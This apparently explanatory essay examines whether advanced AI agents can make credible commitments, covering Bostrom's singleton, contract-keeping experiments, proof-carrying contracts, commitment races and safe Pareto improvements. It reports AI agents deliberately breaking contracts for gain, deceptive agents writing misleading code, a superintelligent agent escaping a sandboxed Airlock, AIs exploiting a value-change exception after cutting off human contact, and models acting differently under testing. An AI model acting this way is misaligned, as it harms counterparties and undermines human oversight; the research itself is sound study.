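In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers whether separate powers might unite by treaty after superintelligent AI arrives. They could gain a great deal by ending wars and arms races, but each would fear that the others were cheating. He is unsure that better technology would solve this, because digital minds could design a weapon while leaving little physical trace. Even reliable lie detectors could fail, because leaders could order subordinates to cheat and hide it from everyone, including the leaders, and then have their own memory of the order erased.

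An enforcer could make such a union last, and might create a singleton even if A and B never merged. Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. His examples include a democracy, a dictatorship, a dominant AI, and a strong set of self-enforcing global norms. By this definition, A and B could keep their own goals and property and still live in a singleton if their enforcer could settle every major dispute between them.

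The parties might try to avoid this by giving the enforcer a narrow task, such as preventing attacks, and deciding everything else themselves. But if the enforcer were strong enough to defeat A and B together, only its own goals would keep it from imposing other rules. If A and B kept enough power to overrule it jointly, the world would remain multipolar. The enforcer could still help defeat either one if it attacked the other, but it might not survive a surprise attack, and it could not protect anyone else from a deal between A and B.

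## Do present AI agents keep the agreements they make?

Consensus-1 is fictional, but language models can already negotiate contracts and carry them out. Companies are starting to use them as agents to pay, order and book on somebody's behalf, and researchers have begun to test whether these agents keep agreements when breaking them would benefit the agent. In the most direct test so far, three recent models broke contracts that their partners were keeping in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

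### A contract with a caterer

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) built ContractSim, a simulation in which a customer and a caterer agree in ordinary English on regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. They carry out the contract over 11 weeks, with the customer paying in odd-numbered weeks and the caterer delivering in even-numbered ones. In most versions, ingredient prices vary and some food spoils. There is no court, and neither side can renegotiate.

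To test promise-keeping separately from bargaining, the researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves and had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry them out in 4,860 games with simple programs as partners. One of these programs keeps its side of the contract until the model breaks it, then stops dealing. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of its games with this program, typically by withholding the last payment after the caterer had delivered everything. It complied on 83% of its turns, the same rate as a customer who makes five of six payments.

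The last payment puts the two sides back in the one-shot trust game, because the caterer has no more food to withhold. GPT-5.6 Sol's average payoff was 6% higher than that of a customer program that complied with its contracts. Some of the models also gained by breaking contracts as caterers:

| Caterer | Games in which it broke the contract first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 |
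| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| Program that complies if it can | 2.8% | 49.0 |

The models broke contracts that a competent caterer could fulfil 95% of the time about as often as those it could fulfil only 55% of the time, so difficulty does not explain these breaches. A preliminary analysis, which used a language model to classify the agents' reasoning, found that 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' were deliberate. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered food until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then stopped because forfeiting the payments was cheaper than continuing.

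The researchers had told the models only to maximize their utility, so an agent that broke a contract was arguably following its instructions. When they added an instruction not to break the contract first, or told the models that the parties would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. These additions also reduced the models' payoffs. With both, the models did about as well as the compliant program when they were customers and much worse when they were caterers.

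Such an instruction works like a penalty for promise-breaking in B's goals, and A has the same difficulty verifying it. A can easily read the instruction, but would also have to know that B's owner is really using it and won't delete it after the last delivery. The owner has a financial reason to delete it. Sajja and colleagues conclude that reliable contracts between agents will need real institutions to support them.

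The models were better at protecting themselves. When the other side never kept its part of the agreement, they nearly always stopped keeping theirs, although Claude Opus 5 was slow to stop when it played the caterer and lost about 20 units per game.

The models were less reliable at deciding which contracts to sign. In a separate set of 162 negotiations between models, 159 ended in agreement, but about 15% of the contracts would have left a party worse off than having no deal. All of these contracts came from the two environments with the most uncertainty. In one of them, only three of the nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. None of the contracts included a clause for bad weeks, such as one letting the caterer make up a shortfall later. The models added such clauses when prompted, but this did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

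### Contracts that software carries out

If agents break promises when they gain by it, another approach is to make breaking them impossible. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a board game called CT-Bench. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, and spend a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. Each starts with 14 chips of its own colour and two green ones for neutral squares. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. A player that doesn't reach it scores nothing. Players can promise to provide chips for each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to keep these promises.

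Six models, most older or smaller than those in ContractSim, each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. Without contracts, they failed to honour 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some failures may have been accidents, because a player can run out of chips. Most of the models played each board only once under each set of rules, so small differences between them are not reliable.

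The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game began. In the formal version, a separate model turned the agreement into a list of squares and the player who would pay for each. Once both players had accepted the list, the game's software transferred the chips automatically, and a player that owed a chip it didn't have scored zero. In the natural-language version, the players' conversation was the contract. A judge model reread it on every turn and decided whether it covered the move.

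Some boards required each player to obtain two chips from the other. Both players finished in 61% of these games without a contract, in 79% with a formal contract and in only 46% with a natural-language one. The players had agreed to pay for about the same number of squares in both kinds of contract, roughly 1.3 each, so they usually needed further deals. Players with natural-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many of these deals as players with formal contracts. When they refused a deal, they cited their contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with formal contracts. They seem to have relied too heavily on a vague agreement that wasn't enough for them to finish.

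The success of formal contracts shows that these agents can benefit from enforcement when somebody else provides it. It is not evidence that the models had become more honest, because the software moved the chips.

On half the boards, Red could reach the goal alone and Blue could not. Without a contract, no model found a deal on any of these boards that made both players better off than if they had never interacted. Formal contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's.

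The scoring makes it hard to find a deal that helps both players. Suppose Red can finish alone in six moves. It spends six of its 16 chips and scores 70, while Blue, which is one red chip short, scores nothing. If each pays for one of the other's moves, Red still spends six chips, so it gains nothing. But if Blue pays for two of Red's moves in return for one, Red scores 75 and Blue scores 65. To get this deal, Red has to notice that a different route, through two blue squares, has become worth taking.

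Many of the models apparently didn't look for such a route. In 49% of the formal contracts on these boards, both players paid for the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to plan a route and a contract together, and settled for an even exchange. This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which contracts transferred points instead of chips and so required no route planning. Those agreements were much more unequal, and a Red player that made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained 7.4 points on average.

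### Agents that publish their programs

In a program game, each party shows the other the program that will act on its behalf. Theorists have mostly studied programs that people wrote, but language models can now write and read programs for these games too.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public library, would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, judged 88% of the programs correctly after the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names. It still judged 84% correctly when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not simply recognizing famous strategies. Models had more trouble judging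 programs that act partly at random.

This accuracy is high but would not be enough for a dangerous deal. If half of all programs were trustworthy and the model made both kinds of error equally often, 88% of the programs it approved would be safe, but A needs to be 92% sure in the trust game where betrayal leaves it with −20. The programs in the library were also not written to fool a language model, and a program that cooperates for ten rounds could still defect in the eleventh.

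In the second part of the study, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code, and after every match the agents saw each other's programs and wrote new ones. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, with ten matches in each run. They told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive whenever it helped, including through misleading code.

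The agents' behavior reflected these instructions. The deceptive ones made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints. The cooperative ones filled their programs with countermeasures and often imitated their opponents' moves. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents in either the prisoner's dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid. One likely reason is that every agent could study its opponent's last program before writing its own next one. A treaty partner that needs to deceive only once would not give A this chance to learn.

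Lin and colleagues, who developed a similar idea independently, had language models repeatedly revise their programs in response to an opponent's code. They report success in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, but there is less temptation to cheat in these games than in the prisoner's dilemma.

In all of these experiments, the researchers ran the programs that the agents submitted, so an agent could write misleading code but could not show one program and run another.

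### Smart contracts and other infrastructure

A smart contract is a program that can hold money and pay it out automatically under stated conditions. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. In the trust game, B could deposit 3 units in a smart contract that pays them to A unless B sends A's share of the proceeds by a certain date. If B makes the payment on the same blockchain, the program can detect it, and neither party has to trust the other or a court.

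The smart contract cannot directly access information from outside the blockchain. If B promises not to build a weapon, the contract has to rely on an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to it. Anyone who can bribe or deceive the oracle can then decide who gets the deposit. Cryptography can prove where a report came from, but not that the report is true.

A smart contract also can't take anything that B didn't put into it. If A is unlikely to notice a breach, B would have to lock up far more than it could gain by cheating. For a breach that would give B control of everything, no deposit would be large enough. On blockchains whose security depends on computing power, a party with most of that power could reverse recent payments, which would be a serious weakness if the parties were superintelligent systems that owned most of the world's computers.

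Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, list commitment devices among several outside systems that agents will need, much as online shopping needed secure web connections. They expect these devices to be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. They also suggest that developers could delay building infrastructure for abilities that are further off.

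Several of those other systems would support promises indirectly. Reputation works only if a cheat can't return under a new name, and software can easily create new accounts. Identity binding would link each agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for what it does. Certifiers could vouch for an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use, and warn others away from agents that lack safeguards. Rollbacks would let people undo some of an agent's actions, such as a mistaken change to somebody's pay.

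Identity information attached to an agent's messages can be easy to strip out, and many of these systems are useful only if most parties adopt them. A rollback can return money but can't undo the disclosure of a secret to a rival. Identity binding also relies on courts that can punish the person or company behind the agent, so it would do little to restrain a superintelligent system that no longer answered to anyone.

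### A proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to prevent breaches instead of punishing them. The agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which also holds any money or documents that the contract covers. The agent can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. Before each use of a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action will not break the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

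The contract is a precise condition on the state of affairs. Write C(*s*) for "state *s* satisfies the contract". Each tool comes with a model of what it might do, which lists every state *s′* that could result from using it in state *s*. The agent must prove that

if C(*s*) holds and the action could lead from *s* to *s′*, then C(*s′*) holds

for every state *s* consistent with what the agent can see. The model must also list at least one result, or the agent could get an action approved merely because the model left it out. The proof has to allow for a limited number of changes that may take place while the Airlock is checking it.

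In the example that the researchers work through, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The family deposits €300 as the agency's fee and gives the Airlock a passport. The contract has three conditions:

- Bookings may not cost more than €2,000 in total, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the consulate.
- Every hotel must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from a language model that both sides chose in advance.

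The agency earns a commission from the Hotel Belvedere, so its agent tries to book a night there for €260. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent cannot prove that the booking satisfies the contract, and the Airlock rejects it. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, but the Airlock has recorded the first answer and returns it. The agent then finds the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and proves that a €900 booking there satisfies the contract. This leaves €1,100 for the other two nights. The agent could not spend €1,200 on them, because it could not prove that the total of €2,100 is within the €2,000 limit.

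Later, the agent reads an emailed request for the passport, supposedly from the visa office. It tries to send the passport, but the address isn't the consulate's, so no proof exists. It also tries to collect the €300 early and fails. Once it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, it can prove that the job is complete. The Airlock then pays the agency without asking the family. A customer like GPT-5.6 Sol in ContractSim could not withhold this last payment, because the money has been in the Airlock from the start.

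Ciliberto and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first, commitment, is that the contract's conditions hold from when it starts until it closes, whatever the agent tries to do. They prove this by induction. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the conditions, and each approved action preserves them, as does the Airlock's own routine between actions. The second, completion, is that the contract can end only in the agreed ways. It may never start because something was missing, it may end with payment after the agent proves the job is done, or it may end with a refund for an agreed reason such as a missed deadline. If there is a deadline, the payment or refund process must begin by then.

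Neither proof depends on what the agent wants. Its motives could matter in two ways, by leading it to request a harmful action or to act without asking. But the Airlock checks proofs from honest and dishonest agents in the same way, and the agent can act only through the Airlock. The check doesn't require knowing that the agency earns a commission or that the email was a trick.

The guarantees do depend on assumptions about everything else:

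| What must be true | In the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only correct proofs | No error lets the agent "prove" that 2,100 is less than 2,000 |
| The Airlock runs as designed | It starts the refund in time if the deadline approaches |
| The tool models include every possible result | A hotel can't add a charge that the model leaves out |
| The records match the world | A booking marked as confirmed really was confirmed |
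| The conditions capture what the parties want | Any trip that meets them is one the family can use |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | It has no second copy of the passport to send |

The conditions may be the hardest part of an agreement for the parties to be sure of. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. An agent could satisfy every term and still book a useless trip. A hotel could also write its description to win a high rating from the language model. If the agent runs on another company's servers, that company sees everything the agent sees.

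The researchers checked their proofs by computer, but they have not yet tested whether agents can find the required proofs quickly enough to do useful work. Even if agents can, the Airlock only stops an agent from doing forbidden things. It can't make the agent do the job, so if the agency loses interest in arranging the holiday, the family gets a refund of its €300 but doesn't get the holiday.

### If the parties were superintelligent

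Some of the failures in these experiments seem to come from a lack of skill. More capable agents would probably remember to plan for bad weeks and find the route that makes a deal worthwhile for both sides. But withholding the last payment was profitable and mostly deliberate, and an agent that plans further ahead would be better at recognizing when its partner can no longer respond. Greater intelligence alone is therefore unlikely to solve this problem, though it might help an agent that cares about keeping its word to do so.

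These rates are weak evidence of how often superintelligent parties would break a treaty. Researchers gave the agents their goals, nothing real was at stake, and current models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test. None of the experiments let an agent rewrite its own goals, inspect its partner's neural network or build a joint successor, so they did not test the most ambitious ways of making commitments.

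A sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, however intelligent the agent that wrote it. Proof-carrying contracts would keep this advantage as agents became more intelligent, but their other assumptions would become harder to satisfy. Ensuring that the agent can act only through the Airlock requires no assumption about its motives, but it does require that the agent be unable to break out. A superintelligent agent might find a flaw in the software or hardware that the designers had missed. If it could send messages to people, the tool models would have to cover everything it might persuade them to do.

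The parties themselves would also remain outside the Airlock. In the travel contract, the Airlock controls one agent, one passport and a limited amount of money, and the agency can do whatever it likes elsewhere. A superintelligent party could keep most of its resources, or a spare copy of itself, outside the Airlock, as it could with GlassNet.

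## When does the power to commit make conflict worse?

Most devices that would let B prove it will keep a promise would also let it prove it will carry out a threat. If B can visibly change its goals so that it hates breaking its word, it can also make itself hate backing down from a demand. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who must agree on how to split $100 and get nothing if they can't. If one agent would suffer enormously from getting less than $80, and the other knows this, the other will probably settle for $20. But if both have changed themselves in this way, both get nothing.

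Suppose that two agents who had not bound themselves would split the money equally:

| | B stays flexible | B insists on $80 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | $50 each | A gets $20, B gets $80 |
| A insists on $80 | A gets $80, B gets $20 | Nothing for either |

A must choose without knowing what B has done. If *p* is the probability that B has bound itself, A expects 80(1 − *p*) dollars from insisting and 50(1 − *p*) + 20*p* dollars from staying flexible. Insisting is better when *p* is below 60%. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each insists 60% of the time, they fail to agree 36% of the time, and each gets $32 on average. Each would get $50 if neither could bind itself, so the ability to commit lowers both payoffs here, although it raised both in the trust game.

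### The race to commit first

If B sees A's commitment before making its own, B does best to accept $20, so both want to commit first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this could push agents to bind themselves much too early. He is concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care, for instance, whether someone maliciously created the situation they face. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless doing so would damage their reputation too much.

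If B learns about A's commitment before settling its own, whether by inspecting A or by predicting what A will do, B has to adapt, even if A commits later in time. An agent can therefore gain by committing before it has studied its rivals, and perhaps before it has thought much about bargaining at all.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, gives an example in its 2026 agenda on preventing such failures. Two AIs can each build a successor that is bound to demand 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both might lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. They could add a clause that withdraws the demand if the other side has made an incompatible one. But a rival that saw the clause could exploit it by demanding more, so each might prefer to leave it out.

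Agents that only want to be treated fairly could also end up at war. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies heavily. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, is bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. These solutions can differ, so each AI could make a demand it considers fair and be punished for it by the other.

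These rules can give quite different answers. If A could use all of a disputed 100 units and B could use only 50, Nash's rule gives each 50, while the other rule gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A punishes anyone who leaves it with less than 67 and B punishes anyone who leaves it with less than 50, no division will satisfy both, and each would consider itself the victim.

### Would capable agents avoid the race?

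Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early applies before an AI has become wise enough to choose well, so even a clever AI might not foresee the problem and choose a better commitment. All the agents would be better off if everyone waited and learned more, but each does better by committing a little sooner.

Others point out that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could bind itself just by altering its code, and might be harder to retaliate against than a human. It might also care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to live among other powerful agents who would exploit a record of weakness. And people do fight, especially where there is no government. He thinks commitment races might be a big problem, but he isn't certain that they are.

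*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. An agent could refuse to simulate or inspect its rivals until it had finished thinking and made its own commitment, so that their threats couldn't influence it.

Demands made this way might still overlap, so the post suggests penalties in proportion to the overlap. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, a small loss. But under the same rule, demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and demands of two thirds or more would leave nothing, so the proposal works only if the two sides have similar ideas of what is fair.

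Within days, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might benefit from making an exception for any opponent that bound itself without foreseeing the exception. Giving way to such an opponent avoids a fight and can't have encouraged the opponent's demand. But if many agents reason like this, rash commitments become advantageous after all, and agents again have a reason to rush to commit first.

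Another defence is to make excessive demands unprofitable. A commenter on the post notes that an agent can punish an unfair offer by refusing it, even if the agent then gets nothing. In the $100 division, B could accept a demand for $80 with a probability slightly below 5/8. A would then expect a little less from demanding $80 than the $50 it could get by asking for half. This deters A only if B follows through on refusing the rest of the time and A foresees that it will. If A bound itself earlier, believing that most agents give in, it will still insist on $80.

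The race therefore seems most dangerous for early AIs that can bind themselves but don't yet understand bargaining well. Mature agents would have better defences, but might inherit commitments from less capable predecessors.

### Why capable agents might still fight

Commitment races are only one way intelligent agents can end up in a fight that none of them wanted. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines a conflict as costly if all the agents involved would have preferred some other available outcome. It distinguishes causes that agents could remove by making commitments and disclosing secrets from causes that would remain.

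| Cause of conflict | Example | Would commitment and disclosure remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | A doubts that B's army is as strong as B claims | Yes, if B can safely prove it |
| Inability to make binding promises | A rising power can't guarantee its future restraint | Yes |
| Miscoordination | Both parties insist on $80 | Not on their own |
| Preferences that favour conflict | Each party wants the other to suffer | Not on their own |

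The first two are the causes of war that Fearon described. Clifton and colleagues see two obstacles to removing them. Adopting the technology that makes cooperation possible might be too risky while AIs are still competing for position, and some of the necessary checks might take more computation than anyone has.

Miscoordination can survive even full knowledge and reliable promises because, as with conditional commitments, the parties still have to settle on the same terms.

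Hostile preferences are harder to handle, though a little spite doesn't necessarily rule out a deal. In the earlier example of a war that would destroy 20 of 100 disputed units, both parties still prefer an equal split to war if each cares half as much about the other's losses as about its own gains. If each cares equally about both, no settlement can be better for both parties than fighting, because any gain in satisfaction for one is an equal loss for the other.

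A love of risk is easier to accommodate. Parties who would rather gamble on a war than take 50 units each would like a coin toss for all 100 even better, since the winner of the war would get only 80. As with Dai's ten-sided die, something must make the loser accept the result.

### Binding oneself never to give in

Miller and colleagues point out that a blackmailer has to convince its victim both that it will do harm if the victim refuses and that it won't if the victim gives in. An AI might change its goals to make both the threat and the promise credible. A potential victim could respond by visibly changing its own goals so that it hates giving in.

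Suppose a blackmailer demands 20 units and threatens to do 50 units of damage if the victim refuses. Carrying out the threat would lose the blackmailer 5 units. If it always carries out its threats when refused, it gains on average only when the victim pays more than one time in five. It therefore has no reason to threaten a victim if it knows beforehand that the victim never pays.

Some blackmailers may bind themselves before they find out whether the victim pays. A victim known to pay might face 100 such threats and lose 2,000 units. A victim that never paid would do better as long as fewer than 40 of the 100 blackmailers went ahead anyway. This comparison assumes that the victim can survive the threats. If a single threat could destroy everything the victim values, never paying could be disastrous even with only a few misinformed blackmailers.

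Refusing every threat would also protect an agent against absurd ones. In a problem called Pascal's mugging, somebody demands a small payment and threatens an astronomical punishment that they almost certainly can't inflict. Suppose a stranger threatens to destroy 10¹⁵ paperclips, and a paperclip maximizer believes there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that this will happen if it refuses to pay. Its expected loss from refusing is 1,000 paperclips, so it would hand over 999, and anyone could exploit it by naming a larger number.

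Defining what the agent should refuse is difficult. Miller and colleagues say that insisting on $80 out of $100 seems close to blackmail, but they ask how it differs from reasonably asking for $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a latte unless the customer pays $3.95. An AI that treated all of these as blackmail couldn't trade. An AI might also want to pay some of its enemies to become allies, which too broad a definition of blackmail could rule out.

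Testing whether a party would act against its own immediate interest by carrying out its threat doesn't distinguish blackmail from ordinary firmness. The blackmailer would be acting against its interest, because it would lose 5 units by attacking. But so would an agent that turned down $40 out of $100 because it wanted an equal split, or a café that poured away coffee at closing time instead of selling it at half price. To tell blackmail from firmness, an agent needs some standard of what it is owed, and other agents may have a different one, as did the two AIs that went to war over the meaning of bullying.

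### Can a target refuse to look?

Leskelä gives a reason to think the power to commit will help cooperation more than extortion. Many ways of making a commitment credible need the other side's help, for example to inspect an agent or set up an arbitrator. A party that expects a good deal will make the effort, while one that expects a threat may not want to hear more. Human institutions have a similar bias. A kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract obliging him to kill his hostages if nobody pays. He could still resolve to kill them, but Leskelä thinks it is unwise for a threatener to bind itself when the target may not be listening.

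Leskelä's argument is strongest when checking is voluntary and takes a lot of work, as it would with a large neural network. It is weaker once the parties have agreed to inspect each other. If A reads all of B's goals to check that B will disarm, A will also discover that B is bound to attack unless A pays. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* acknowledges that being able to read each other's decision procedures might make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive. The parties could preserve much of the asymmetry Leskelä describes by using an arbitrator that reports only on the promises both have asked it to check.

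Refusing to look is also risky for A. If B has bound itself to the threat anyway, it will attack even if A never learned of the threat, and A will have lost its chance to give in. A's refusal protects it only if B expects the refusal and therefore doesn't make the threat.

Leskelä makes an exception for what she calls "dumber mechanisms", which are devices simple enough for outsiders to understand without the owner's help. For example, an army may mobilise troops that would be too costly to recall, or a company may make an investment that it can't reverse. Such devices are well suited to destructive threats but may be too crude for a complicated trade agreement. This is a large exception, because some of the worst threats are very simple. Specifying "destroy the city if attacked" takes much less detail than specifying a fair exchange of technology.

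Even a simple device can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. Leskelä says that the Soviet Union hardly mentioned its automatic retaliation system to outsiders. A device can also be less reliable than it looks if its owner has arranged its surroundings to make it fail. Those making threats would therefore still have some trouble proving that they would carry them out, though probably less trouble than parties to a complex contract would have proving their commitment.

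### Making a clash less destructive

If agents can't always avoid incompatible demands, they might agree in advance to make the result less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced a way to do this, called a safe Pareto improvement. It is a change to how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off as under the original bargaining, however that would have gone.

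In one example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each can raise an army and demand the desert, or raise one only for defence and let the other have it.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3 each (war) | Aliceland gets 2, Bobbesia gets 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | Aliceland gets 0, Bobbesia gets 2 | 1 each |

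The two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions and have no idea what the commissions will choose. But each parliament can give its commission new instructions, on condition that the other does the same. Under these instructions, the commissions must not raise armies, and they must treat a clash between two unarmed claims as though it were worth −3, as bad as a war, although it would really be worth 1 to each country.

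The commissions now face the payoffs in the table, so they should make the same demands as before. But if both demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −3. In one equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know how often the commissions will make demands, because neither country can end up worse off in any case.

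Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption seems reasonable for a delegate that cares only about the payoffs in its instructions, but it is more doubtful for one that knows the −3 is fictional and also cares about its country.

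Each side must also be sure that the other has given its delegate the agreed instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) handles this with promises, such as a promise to disarm, whose breach others can see from how the game is played.

### Stopping demands from rising

The same idea applies to the $100 division. The parties keep their demands but agree that if those demands are incompatible, each gets $20 instead of nothing. If each still insists on $80 in 60% of cases, they still clash 36% of the time, but each party's average payoff rises from $32 to $39.20.

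But under the agreement, neither A nor B has a reason to keep insisting only 60% of the time. If B is flexible, A gets $80 by insisting and $50 by staying flexible. If B insists, A gets $20 either way. A never does worse by insisting, and neither does B, so both always insist and get $20 each, less than the $32 they averaged without the agreement. Insurers face the same problem, known as moral hazard, when insured people take less care.

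The agreement helps only if the parties choose their demands as though a clash still left them with nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two versions of this condition, with provisional names:

- **Participation independence:** B makes the same demand whether or not A has accepted the agreement.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** B makes the demand it would have made if it had never expected A to accept.

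The second condition is stricter. If B expects such an agreement in 20 years, it might spend those years building a more aggressive successor. The successor could make the same demands of everyone, and so meet the first condition, even though B would have built a milder one without the agreement. To check the second condition, A would have to work out what B would otherwise have done. It is not yet clear whether parties would need to insist on the stricter condition.

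The size of the fallback payment also matters. A flexible B that faces a demand for $80 gets $20, so a fallback payment of $20 only removes the penalty for clashing. If the payment were $30, B would do better by clashing than by giving in, and the agreement would directly reward stubbornness.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies similar reasoning to programs that can read each other's code. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between two people. The first person gets a payoff of 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, the second person's payoffs are the reverse, and both get 1 from slot 3. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite slot, the two people don't meet and both get 0. A renegotiating program first works out what would happen if both insisted. If the result is bad for both people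 and the other program is willing to make the same change, it switches to slot 3.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party will want to use such a program if it believes nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, each will be willing to fall back at least as far as the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this guarantees each person 1. The guarantee is weaker when one party could take everything. If A could get all $100, B's guaranteed minimum is $0.

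### Selling the losses from a clash

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose another way to keep demands from rising. Under their proposal, a clash is still just as bad for the parties, but someone else gets the value it would have destroyed.

One example is the game of chicken, in which each driver can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both swerve, each gets 3. The total is −18 after a crash and 6 otherwise. The drivers agree to declare their moves without driving. If both declare "dare", they carry out one of the outcomes worth 6 in total and pay 24 to an outsider, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash.

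Before the drivers choose their moves, they sell the right to receive that payment. In one equilibrium, each driver dares one time in six, so both dare one time in 36, and the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. The drivers split the price equally, so each gains a third of a unit whatever happens next, and neither has any new reason to dare.

This works only if the drivers make no other commitments before the sale, since they could otherwise use those commitments to make a crash more likely and raise the price. The buyer must have no influence on the game, and the price must not change what the drivers believe about each other. The drivers must also be able to pay 24 when it is due. If only two superintelligent groups were left, there might be no outsider to sell to. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that separate pairs of players could swap these rights instead, but that also requires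 other players.

### Choosing an improvement in time

The parties still have to agree on which improvement to use. If both insist on $80, they could replace the clash with $20 each, or with $20 for A and $40 for B, and they may argue over this choice as stubbornly as over the original $100. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared several methods on randomly generated games, 50,000 at each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting players pay each other made improvements larger and available much more often, but it also tended to make choosing between them a harder bargaining problem, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

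Timing may be an even greater difficulty. One kind of safe Pareto improvement gives a threatener something less harmful to threaten. A might adopt a "surrogate goal", such as hating green paperclips, and give in to threats to make them exactly as often as it would give in to threats of bombing. If making green paperclips is easier for B than bombing, B will switch to that threat. If A then refuses B's demand, B makes paperclips instead of bombing a city. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that surrogate goals may work only if A adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. If A fixed its demands first, it could demand more, knowing that threats would later be directed at a harmless goal.

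The Center expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but fears that they or their developers might rule them out by mistake. A developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could avoid this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach a human. But an AI would have a motive to misuse this exception if it could cut off contact with people or pass off another change of values as a surrogate goal.

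The Center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out these improvements, and says most have reasoned poorly about the subject so far. It also worries that its own advice could backfire by making AIs delay commitments that would have helped. An AI that waits has time to learn how to bargain safely, but its rivals may commit first.

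## What would such commitments mean for people and states?

People would have to live with the result whether advanced AIs fight or cooperate, and they might have no part in any agreement. Most of the methods by which AIs could bind themselves require each party to read the other's goals, program or reasoning. People might not be able to do this with superintelligent systems, even if two such systems could do it with each other.

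### Promises from an AI to humans

Suppose an AI does not care about people, but people can still shut it down. They might offer to let it grow into a superintelligence if it promises to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future they would like. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people should not make this deal. In the trust game, people are A and the AI is B, and nobody can impose the penalty *c* once the AI is a superintelligence.

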